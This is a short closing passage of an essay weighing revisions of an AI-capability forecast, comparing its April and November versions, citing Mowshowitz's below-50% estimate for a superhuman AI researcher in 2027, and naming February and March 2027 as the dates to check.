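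I find the April revision the most convincing and the November one the least. The November forecast moved the furthest in response to a single assessment, and Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence for it. Mowshowitz, who takes the possibility seriously, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. None of the four milestones had arrived by early December 2026. The first dates to check are February 2027, the filtered model's median, and March 2027, when the original scenario predicts a superhuman coder. If companies deliberately slow down before then, nobody will be able to score the November forecast, because it assumes that they don't.
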